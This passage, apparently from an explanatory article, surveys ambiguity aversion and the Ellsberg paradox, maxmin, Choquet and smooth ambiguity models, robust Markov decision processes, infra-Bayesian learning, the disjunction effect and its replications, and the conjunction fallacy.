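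The usual explanation is that people prefer known chances. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, whereas a bet on black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3, whereas a bet on red-or-yellow could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when they are unknown. They call the preference for known chances "ambiguity aversion". Most experiments use a simpler version, also Ellsberg's, with one urn that is half red and half black and another of unknown composition.

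### How common ambiguity aversion is

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 such experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse. Ellsberg suggested in 2011 that the result might depend on the kind of bet, since experimenters had concentrated on bets to win money at moderate odds.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested this with 501 people. Each subject chose a colour before hearing anything about the bets. They then chose between a bag with a known share of winning chips and a bag of unknown composition, where their own colour counted. In the four conditions with only gains or only losses, they chose as follows:

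| Bet | Share choosing the known chance |
|---|---|
| Win €20, even chance | 61% |
| Lose €20, even chance | 52% |
| Win €20, one chance in ten | 42% |
| Lose €20, one chance in ten | 37% |

Only the first row shows the classic pattern, and the effect was small. The median subject considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance of winning. In each of these conditions, between 63% and 78% of subjects gave answers compatible with complete neutrality. The rest tended to avoid ambiguity for even-chance gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it for unlikely gains and even-chance losses.

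A Dutch panel study found a similar dependence on likelihood when people bet on the stock market rather than on urns. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) asked 2,177 people, in up to six waves, to choose between these bets and lotteries with known chances. For each event they estimated a matching probability, the known chance of winning that the person found as attractive as the bet. On average it was 0.36 both for a €1,000 investment rising above €1,100 in six months and for it falling below €950. For a bet that paid in either case, it was only 0.42. People therefore favoured ambiguous bets when the event was unlikely and known chances when it was likely.

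People differ widely around these averages. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted their panel into four types, each with 20–30% of the sample. One type was close to neutral, one was averse to ambiguity and one slightly preferred it. People in the fourth chose so erratically that their choices revealed little about their attitudes. An agent that modelled every user as ambiguity averse would be wrong about most of them.

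Lack of skill with probabilities does not explain the aversion. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, ran an experiment with 84 actuaries at a professional congress and another with 125 students, and found ambiguity aversion in both groups. Dislike of complexity explained part of the students' behaviour but not the actuaries'.

Suspicion is a more serious rival explanation. In a typical experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* removed this asymmetry but kept the ambiguity, and subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) let subjects choose the events they bet on and found that a large majority were neutral toward ambiguity and few were averse to it. But in Kocher and colleagues'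 study the experimenters did not know the contents of the bag either, and 61% of subjects in the classic condition still avoided it. Suspicion probably explains some of the original pattern, but the evidence conflicts on how much.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 to replace the single probability with a set of them. An act f is worth its worst expected utility over the set C:

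V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

where s runs over the possible states, here the three colours. The agent chooses the act with the highest V, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

For the urn, let q be the probability of black. The number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 60, so q ranges from 0 to 2/3. With a utility of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing:

| Bet | Expected utility | Worst value of q | Worth |
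|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Black | q | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

This gives both of Ellsberg's preferences without contradiction, because the agent evaluates different bets with different probabilities. It assumes there are no black balls when it evaluates a bet on black, and 60 when it evaluates a bet on red-or-yellow.

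The set doesn't have to contain every possible composition. Someone who is sure that there are at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls puts q between 2/9 and 4/9. Black is then worth 2/9 and red-or-yellow 5/9, and the preferences are the same. Any range that extends to both sides of 1/3 gives the pattern.

Maxmin agents can also gain by tossing a coin to choose between bets. With the full range, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If the agent uses a fair coin to choose between them, the chance of winning is ½q + ½(2/3 − q) = 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 1/3. An expected-utility maximiser never gains by randomising between two equally good options. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this gain by requiring independence only for mixtures with an act that has the same outcome in every state.

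### Choquet expected utility and the smooth model

Schmeidler also developed an alternative that keeps one number for each event but drops additivity. A capacity v assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives an event less than it gives a narrower event contained in it. For the urn, we can take the worst-case probability of each event:

- v(red) = 1/3, v(black) = v(yellow) = 0
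- v(red or black) = v(red or yellow) = 1/3, v(black or yellow) = 2/3

Black and yellow each get 0, but together they get 2/3.

To evaluate an act, one computes its Choquet integral, which works like rank-dependent utility with v in place of the weighted probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 for black, $50 for red and nothing for yellow, and utility is equal to dollars:

1. The best outcome comes with black, and v(black) = 0, so $100 gets a weight of 0.
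2. The event of winning at least $50 is red-or-black, with v = 1/3. Subtracting the 0 already used leaves a weight of 1/3 for $50.
3. The whole urn has v = 1, which leaves 2/3 for $0.
4. The ticket is worth 0 × 100 + 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 0, or about $16.70.

Maxmin gives the same answer, since the worst case for this ticket is an urn with no black balls. The two theories agree whenever the capacity is convex, as it is here. A capacity v is convex if v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for any two events A and B.

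Capacities that are not convex can describe people who like ambiguity. If there are ten colours and a maxmin agent has no reason to favour any of them, it can't value a bet on one colour at more than a known 10% chance, because some probability in its set must give that colour 10% or less. A non-convex capacity can give it 20%. The model that von Gaudecker and colleagues fitted to their panel has this flexibility. At the median estimates, a bet on an event the person considers 25% likely is worth about as much as a known 37% chance, and a bet on one they consider 75% likely is worth only about as much as a known 57% chance.

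Maxmin looks only at the worst probability in the set. The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses all of them. The agent assigns a weight μ(P) to each candidate probability P and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(expected utility of f under P)

where a concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity and a straight line makes it neutral. Suppose it thinks that the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. Then black is as good as a known chance of 1/6, and red-or-yellow is as good as a known chance of about 0.62. Both are below the known alternatives, 1/3 and 2/3, but far less so than under maxmin. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the agent comes to maxmin.

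All three theories predict that people will use a free hedge, but Kuzmics and colleagues found that most of their subjects did not. The subjects could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow from an urn of unknown composition. They had to say in advance how they would bet after seeing each possible result of two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn. The most common plan, which 13 of the 27 subjects chose, was to bet on whichever colour came up twice, or on white if the two draws differed.

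Whatever the urn contains, that plan is worse than betting on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. The two orders are equally likely, so the alternative has exactly a 50% chance of winning after mixed draws, against 49% for white. The standard ambiguity models rule out any act if another is better in every state. Yet 18 of the 27 subjects chose plans that were worse than another plan in this way. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 83%) and the task is harder than Ellsberg's. Still, 15 of the 17 people who bet on white after both mixed results said they would also have bet on white without any draws, so the two patterns probably have the same cause. If so, maxmin and related models describe Ellsberg's choices but don't explain them.

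### Robust decision processes

A theory that describes people poorly may still be a sensible design for a machine. Engineers often know an agent's environment only approximately, and they have their own version of maxmin. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability of moving to each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, a set of possible transition models replaces the single one. The agent plans for the worst of them:

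V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′) · V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, U(s, a) is the set of distributions over the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A planner can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case.

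The recursion takes a separate minimum in every state, which is valid only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst model for one state is compatible with the worst model for any other. Suppose a delivery robot must cross two bridges in turn to make a delivery worth 100. Exactly one bridge is icy, but the robot doesn't know which. An icy bridge stops it 30% of the time and a clear one 10%. Whichever bridge is icy, the chance of crossing both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the trip is worth 63 (ignoring discounting). The recursion, however, treats both bridges as icy and values the trip at 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49. If the robot could instead hand the parcel to another courier for a guaranteed 55, it would do so and lose 8 in expected value.

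There are two main kinds of rectangular set. In an sa-rectangular set, an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it picks separately for every state, but its choices for the actions in that state can be linked. If an agent can bet on black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn, an sa-rectangular adversary can choose the worst urn for each bet, so tossing a coin to pick the bet doesn't help. An s-rectangular adversary has to choose one urn before the coin lands, so tossing the coin guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. In the s-rectangular case, the recursion must therefore maximise over probability distributions on actions, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that every optimal policy may be random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relates the two cases to two-player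 games, in which the players take turns in the sa-rectangular case and move simultaneously in the s-rectangular case.

Researchers introduced non-rectangular sets to avoid the kind of excessive caution in the bridge example. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only s- and sa-rectangular sets work with dynamic programming in full generality. Some other sets work in a weaker sense. A designer who uses any of the remaining sets to make a robot less cautious has to give up the simple recursion.

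### Infra-Bayesianism

The robust planner above takes its set of models as given and does not learn. The AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probabilities.

They start from a weakness in the guarantees for Bayesian learners, the strongest of which assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A household robot can't meet this condition, because the people around it are too complex to simulate and they react to what it does. If every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule still shifts probability towards some of them, and the agent can become confident in a bad model.

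For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe, so it can leave some things open. For example, it might describe the motion of a cup precisely but allow a wide range of behaviour from the person holding it. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies within the set, even if that distribution changes from day to day or in response to the agent. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and some are more informative than others.

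Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure learning by regret. For a true hypothesis M and T rounds of interaction, they define it as

regret = T × (the best reward that M guarantees per round) − (the agent's expected total reward)

in the worst environment that M allows. Suppose the most useful true hypothesis says that a certain action earns at least 0.7 on average. An agent with low regret must then earn about 700 or more over 1,000 rounds. It doesn't have to match the best action in hindsight, which would be hopeless in some of these environments, where the regret from that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

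Their algorithm forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the market's forecasts contradict it, and a further pessimistic bettor makes money when the forecasts overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error. The agent chooses actions that are forecast to do well or that help distinguish between hypotheses.

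Appel and Kosoy show that, for robust decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, their algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew in proportion to T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, and the old one by a factor of less than 5. But Appel and Kosoy assume a limit on total reward that the earlier result did not need, and their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same growth in T.

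Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the state does not change. The agent stores a finite list of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b an offset. Each pair values a reward function f at λ · E_μ[f] + b, and the agent judges f by the lowest of these values. When it observes an event, it restricts μ to that event and adds to b the value that the pair assigned to the possibilities now ruled out. The agent keeps this value, which an ordinary Bayesian discards, so that its later choices agree with its original plan. Otherwise, new information can lead an ambiguity-averse agent to reverse its plan. If the list has only one pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

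Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a choice between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world that was all. In a risky world, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world. Some of the median regrets were:

| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky |
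|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | (same as correct prior) |

In the mostly risky setting, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior met a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4%. The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the prior is. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm as long as it thought a risky world more than 4% likely. A prior of 50%, or even 10%, on a risky world would have prevented most of the damage. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds grow linearly with time. The favourable √T result is for an algorithm that needs too much computation to run on problems of any substantial size.

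### Excessive caution and the choice of the set

The bottom row of the table shows the regret that results from planning for the worst case. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It could rule out the trap only by pulling the better arm, and its decision rule did not allow that risk.

A larger set makes this worse, so it matters who chooses the set and how. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change at every step. The agent always takes the second arm because its probability of reward is at least 0.4, even if the first keeps giving more rewards. The agent would switch completely if the designer raised the first arm's lower limit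 from 0.3 to 0.41, but raising that arm's upper limit from 0.7 to 1 would change nothing. Aryal and colleagues object that a Bayesian agent needs an arbitrary prior in this situation, but the maxmin agent is just as sensitive to the lower limits as a Bayesian agent is to its prior. They also note that a uniform prior over the permitted range would lead to the same choice as maxmin.

These limits are easy to justify for an urn, where someone has counted the red balls. In robotics, designers often train an agent in a simulator and use the set of all models within some distance of the simulator. They have to choose that distance by judging how good the simulator is. The smooth model has the same problem, because it needs weights on all the candidate probabilities.

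The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a more fundamental criticism in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), where they rejected the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They argued that if these choices were rational, it would also be rational to let sunk costs influence a decision or to avoid free information. They also denied that the sets and capacities in these theories are beliefs in economists' usual sense. They suggested that Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary life, where the other party can often manipulate the odds.

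Chen's experiment supports the last point, at least for some subjects. The argument about sunk costs is relevant to infra-Bayesian agents because their offset b carries forward the value of outcomes that can no longer happen. The offset can affect which pair on the list is lowest, and therefore which action the agent takes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would presumably call this a defect, whereas Aryal and colleagues present it as the way to keep the agent's choices consistent over time.

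*Decision theory under uncertainty*, a survey by Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), mentions this dispute as one of the "hot debates". Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the odd behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. For example, a person who foresees that some information would make her abandon a good plan has a reason to avoid that information. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler answered that choosing a prior without information to support it is itself arbitrary, and that admitting one has no prior can be more rational than acting as if one did.

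In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing a real weakness in the Bayesian method, which lacks an account of what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. A theory based on sets of probabilities also needs an account of what makes a set reasonable and how an agent should form it.

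## Deciding before an outcome is known: the disjunction effect

The usual choices between Ellsberg's bets violate P2, but they don't directly test the reasoning of Savage's businessman, who asks what he would do after each possible election result. In the early 1990s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested that reasoning in experiments. They reported that some people would make the same choice whichever outcome was announced, but a different choice while the outcome was unknown, and called this the disjunction effect.

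### The gamble, the holiday and the prisoner's dilemma

In Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), people imagined that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then said whether they would take it again. In one version, each of three groups of 71 people faced a different situation. Among those told they had won the first gamble, 69% accepted the second, compared with 57% of those told they had lost and 38% of those who would learn the result only after deciding. Another 98 people answered all three questions over two to three weeks, with similar results (69%, 59% and 36%).

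The second problem offered students a very cheap holiday in Hawaii just after an exam. According to Sacramento State's *Decision Making & Reasoning*, they could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days, when they would have their exam result. The fee is wasted for anyone who would buy the holiday after either result. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, on average, 55.5% of students who already knew their result chose to buy. Most of the students who didn't know their result put off the decision.

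In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each earns more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants played a series of games, each against a different student. They defected in 97% of games when they knew that their opponent had defected and in 84% when they knew that their opponent had cooperated, but in only 63% when they didn't know.

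### Reasons that depend on the outcome

Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people look for a reason to act, and that the reason depends on the outcome. A winner can tell herself that she will still be $100 ahead even if she loses the next gamble. A loser can hope to win the money back. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and is often reluctant to think through both cases, so she may not notice that they lead to the same choice. In support of this, Tversky and Shafir observed that people satisfied the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would do after each outcome.

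They also showed how prospect theory can produce the pattern. Suppose that a person who knows the result counts it as part of her total, but that a person who doesn't know it ignores the first gamble altogether. With an exponent of 0.88, losses weighted 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and probabilities taken at face value, the comparisons are:

| Situation | Value of gambling again | Value of stopping |
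|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | ½v(400) + ½v(100) = 126 | v(200) = 106 |
| Lost $100 | ½v(100) + ½v(−200) = −90 | v(−100) = −129 |
| Not told | ½v(200) + ½v(−100) = −12 | 0 |

She accepts in the first two situations and refuses in the third. If she had worked through both cases while waiting, the advantage of gambling would have been the average of 20 and 39, and she would have accepted. The model also predicts that people will accept more often as the stakes grow, but Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020) found the opposite in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*.

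### Replications

The holiday result has held up better than the gamble. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated both experiments closely with 890 people online. They measured the effects by Cramér's V, which is 0 if people's choices don't depend on what they know and 1 if they depend on it completely:

| Problem | Original V (95% interval) | Replication V (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
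| Holiday ("paying to know") | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.37) |
| Gamble | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39) | 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.20) |

The results were very similar when the same people answered every version. The intervals for the gamble overlap, so a weak effect remains possible. But V would also be positive if winners and losers chose differently, so a small V is not much evidence that people waiting to learn the outcome behave unusually.

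Anton Kühberger and colleagues had already failed in 2001 to reproduce the gamble result. Broekaert and colleagues report that Kühberger's team found no significant effect with the original stakes converted to Austrian schillings, with lower stakes, or with students who believed they were risking their own money.

Broekaert and colleagues varied imaginary stakes from a $50 win or $25 loss up to a $400 win or $200 loss. In their first experiment, the 94 people who answered all three kinds of question in random order showed no disjunction effect. The second experiment, with 822 attentive participants, varied the order of the questions. When the questions with an unknown outcome came first, people accepted the gamble more often not knowing the outcome than after either a win or a loss, the reverse of the original finding. When those questions came last, the acceptance rate for an unknown outcome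 fell between the other two rates.

The order mattered mainly for people who had turned down at least one single gamble. In this more risk-averse group, acceptance dropped slightly when the outcome was still unknown if the questions about known outcomes came first, though the drop's statistical significance depended on how the test handled ties. This fits poorly with Tversky and Shafir's explanation. Answering the questions about a known win and a known loss first should remind people of what they would do in each case and so remove the effect, but the effect appeared, if at all, only in this order. Broekaert and colleagues account for the order effects with a quantum-like model, in which the possible outcomes interfere with one another.

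### Announcing an outcome is not conditioning on it

Many researchers have taken the group percentages as evidence against classical probability. By the law of total probability,

P(accept) = P(win) × P(accept | win) + P(lose) × P(accept | lose)

With 69% and 57% as the conditional probabilities, the right-hand side is 63%. It would be at least 57% whatever the probability of winning, but only 38% accepted.

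Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, show that this argument combines numbers from two different probability distributions in one equation. If the first gamble had really taken place and nobody in the uninformed group knew the result, half of them would have won. Winners and losers couldn't react to results they didn't know, so 38% of each would accept the second gamble. The law then gives 0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 38% = 38%. Among people who hear their results, it gives 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 57% = 63%. The law holds in both cases, and probability theory doesn't require the two totals to be equal.

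Conditioning on a win means looking only at the people who won, whereas announcing a win is an intervention, because it changes what people know and therefore what they do. The same distinction is central to the study of causation. For example, the death rate among people who happen to take a drug may differ from what the rate would be if everyone were given it.

Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, accept this reply if "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent actually does. Some psychologists instead use the phrase for what the player expects. On that reading, the law is a substantive claim about how people decide only if we also assume that every uninformed player is already certain of one move or the other and acts as if someone had announced it. Nasu and Maruyama drop that assumption and let each player have a degree of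 expectation between 0 and 1. They prove that their classical model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%. This removes the supposed conflict with probability theory, but it also means that three rates alone can't test the model.

### The disjunction law

The gamble percentages don't show a violation of the sure-thing principle either. The principle applies only to people who would make the same choice after both outcomes, and some people's choices depend on the news. The following invented population of 100 people satisfies it completely:

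| People | After a win | After a loss | While waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | accept | accept | accept |
| 31 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 19 | refuse | accept | refuse |
| 12 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

In total, 69 accept after a win, 57 after a loss and 38 while waiting, exactly as in the experiment.

Group percentages can still reveal a violation if they are extreme enough. If 69 of 100 people accept after a win, 31 refuse. If 57 accept after a loss, 43 refuse. At most 31 + 43 = 74 people refuse in at least one case, so at least 26 accept in both. By the sure-thing principle, those 26 must also accept while waiting. In general, if x_A is the share who would act on hearing that event A happened, x_notA the share who would act on hearing that it didn't, and x_U the share who act without knowing, then

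x_U ≥ x_A + x_notA − 1

The same argument applies to refusing. At least (1 − x_A) + (1 − x_notA) − 1 of the people refuse in both cases, so at least that share must refuse while waiting. Rearranging gives x_U ≤ x_A + x_notA. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the two limits together the disjunction law:

x_A + x_notA − 1 ≤ x_U ≤ x_A + x_notA

For the gamble, the lower limit is 26% and the upper limit is above 100%, so 38% is well within the law. They also prove that no stricter test is possible with three group percentages, because whenever the percentages satisfy the law, some population that obeys the sure-thing principle would produce them. In the holiday problem, the two shares of informed buyers add up to 111%, so the share among uninformed students would have to fall below 11%, not just below half, to break the law.

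Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma results do fall below the lower limit, which is 97 + 84 − 100 = 81%. Players defected in only 63% of games where they didn't know the other player's move. Sampling error aside, in at least 18% of cases a player would have defected against either known move but cooperated when the move was unknown.

Later games have not repeated this result. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, had 72 students play 150 rounds each. The students defected in 80.1% of rounds when they knew the other player had defected, 69.9% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 64.1% when they didn't know. The last figure is significantly below the other two, but far above the lower limit of 50%. Shan (2022), in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, tabulates seven other prisoner's dilemma games. In four of them, players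 defected less often when they didn't know the other player's choice than in either known condition, but the results of all seven satisfy the disjunction law.

### Individual violations and random error

When the same people answer all three questions, we can count violations person by person instead of relying on group percentages. In Tversky and Shafir's study, 26 of the 98 people accepted after a win and after a loss but refused while waiting, and 4 did the reverse. If we take each answer as a settled preference, these 30 people violated the sure-thing principle.

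Broekaert and colleagues object to doing so, because an answer may be a random draw from someone's tendency to accept. Suppose that all 98 people had the same tendencies to accept, 69%, 59% and 36%, and answered each question independently. The expected number who accept twice and then refuse is 98 × 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or about 25.5, and the expected number who do the reverse is 98 × 0.31 × 0.41 × 0.36, or about 4.5. The total is 30, the number observed. The calculation also matches the frequencies of the other six answer patterns to within about one percentage point. So random answers could account for all 30 violations, and there is no sign of a distinct group who reliably accept, accept and refuse.

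But the calculation takes the low acceptance rate of 36% as given, and the noisy-rational model can't explain that rate if everyone is alike. While a noisy-rational person is waiting to learn the outcome, the advantage of gambling is the average of its advantages after a win and after a loss. If β stays the same, the chance of accepting must therefore lie between 59% and 69%.

People could instead differ, as in the invented population above, and make errors as well. There is a simple check on this explanation. If a person's errors are independent, the chance of accepting after both outcomes is the product of two probabilities, which can't exceed the smaller of them. The smaller one can't exceed the chance of accepting while waiting. Averaged over any mixture of noisy-rational people, the share who accept after both outcomes therefore can't exceed the share who accept while waiting. The answer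 patterns that Broekaert and colleagues collected from several studies give:

| Study | People | Accepted after both outcomes | Accepted while waiting | Violated the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 38% | 39% | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 28% | 60% | 11% |
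| Broekaert and colleagues, known outcomes first | 407 | 45% | 67% | 11% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown outcomes first | 415 | 39% | 70% | 14% |

Only the original study fails the check, by about five people, which could easily be chance. The gamble experiments therefore give little reason to think that people violate the sure-thing principle by more than random error.

The same kind of error can't explain the original prisoner's dilemma figures, because any mixture of noisy-rational players with a constant β also obeys the disjunction law. Players might make more errors when they don't know the opponent's move, though. That would move their choices towards an even split, and 63% is closer to 50% than 84% or 97% is.

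### When the act changes the event

Even a perfectly rational person can violate the businessman's principle if the purchase affects the election. Judea Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, discusses an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help the Democrat, whom the businessman thinks would be a disaster for the city. Some invented utilities make the point:

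| | Republican wins | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 110 | 10 |
| Don't buy | 100 | 0 |

Buying is better by 10 whoever wins. But suppose buying before the election raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The expected utility is then 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 10 = 50 if he buys and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 if he doesn't. So he should buy after the election, whoever wins, but not before it.

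Jeffrey proposed applying the sure-thing principle only when the event is independent of the act. Pearl considers this too strict because it rules out cases where act and event are merely correlated, as when certain kinds of people are more likely to seek a treatment. He requires only that doing one act rather than the other not change the event's probability. In *The Sure Thing*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2021) likewise derive the principle for causal settings from coherent preferences and a condition of causal independence, and deny that it is a principle of logic.

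The gamble and the holiday satisfy both conditions, because a second bet can't change how the first coin landed and a holiday can't change an exam result. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies Pearl's condition, since the players can't influence each other, but it may not satisfy Jeffrey's. A student might take her own choice as evidence of what a similar student will do, and so expect the other to cooperate if she does. Once she knows the other's move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and she defects. Whether cooperating before she knows is a mistake depends on whether people should act on that kind of evidence, which decision theorists have long disputed.

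She may also be inclined to cooperate. Xin and colleagues fitted a model of the decision process to their students' choices and response times. Students who didn't know the opponent's move initially leaned more towards cooperation than those who knew the opponent had defected. As they deliberated, they also favoured defection less strongly than students who knew the opponent's move, whichever move it was. Motives like these don't arise in a gamble on a coin toss, so the prisoner's dilemma results may not carry over to other decisions made before an outcome is known.

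### Predicting people who are waiting for news

An agent that had observed only people who knew the result of the first gamble might average their choices and predict that 63% of people would accept the second gamble before knowing the result. This would have been 25 percentage points too high for Tversky and Shafir's subjects, and too low for most of the groups that Broekaert and colleagues studied. The disjunction law allows anything from 26% to 100%, even if everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. To predict more accurately, the agent has to include what the person knows as a variable in its model and learn from people who don't yet know the result. A fixed correction for the disjunction effect would often make its predictions worse, since even the direction of the difference varies between studies.

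A safer prediction is that many people will pay to postpone a decision when they can, and doing so can be reasonable. For example, a student who wants the holiday as a reward for passing, but would stay at home to study after failing, has a good reason to pay $5 and wait. An assistant that treated the payment as a bias and booked the holiday immediately would sometimes act against the student's wishes.

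The assistant could ask what the student would do after each result. If the answers are the same, and buying now would not affect the result, the student gains nothing useful by paying the fee. The question may itself change the student's choice, since Tversky and Shafir's subjects followed the principle once they were aware of their preferences. That change would be welcome if the assistant's purpose is to help the student, but if its purpose is to learn how people behave when nobody asks, it would have to keep those answers separate from its other data.

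## Probability judgements that do not add up

Most of the evidence so far comes from people's choices, but researchers can also ask people how likely something is. An AI system might do the same when it consults a dispatcher about a bridge closure or a doctor about a diagnosis. The answers often break the rules of probability. Researchers disagree about how much of the error comes from people's beliefs and how much from turning those beliefs into numbers.

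### The conjunction fallacy

"A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, because A is true whenever both are. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and thought that people were judging how closely Linda resembled each description.

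Critics replied that people might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or might understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. Costello and Watts (2012) report in *Surprisingly Rational* that the fallacy rate falls to between 10% and 50% in experiments that use bets or list "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, and to between 20% and 40% when the question is about frequencies. The original rate was therefore inflated, but people still commit the fallacy after these changes.

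Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people online. Each person saw one version of the question "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are…?" and a matching question about James, a college dropout from a Bohemian family who went to Asia to learn crafts. The average answers were:

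| Version | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely group (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely group (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the average estimate for the conjunction was about twice that for bank tellers, and the stricter wording "and are" made no difference. For James there was no effect, although a Republican artist surely resembles him more than a Republican does. Each person gave only one of the four estimates, so the comparison is between group averages and nobody contradicted themselves, which matters for the explanations below.

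### Parts that outweigh the whole

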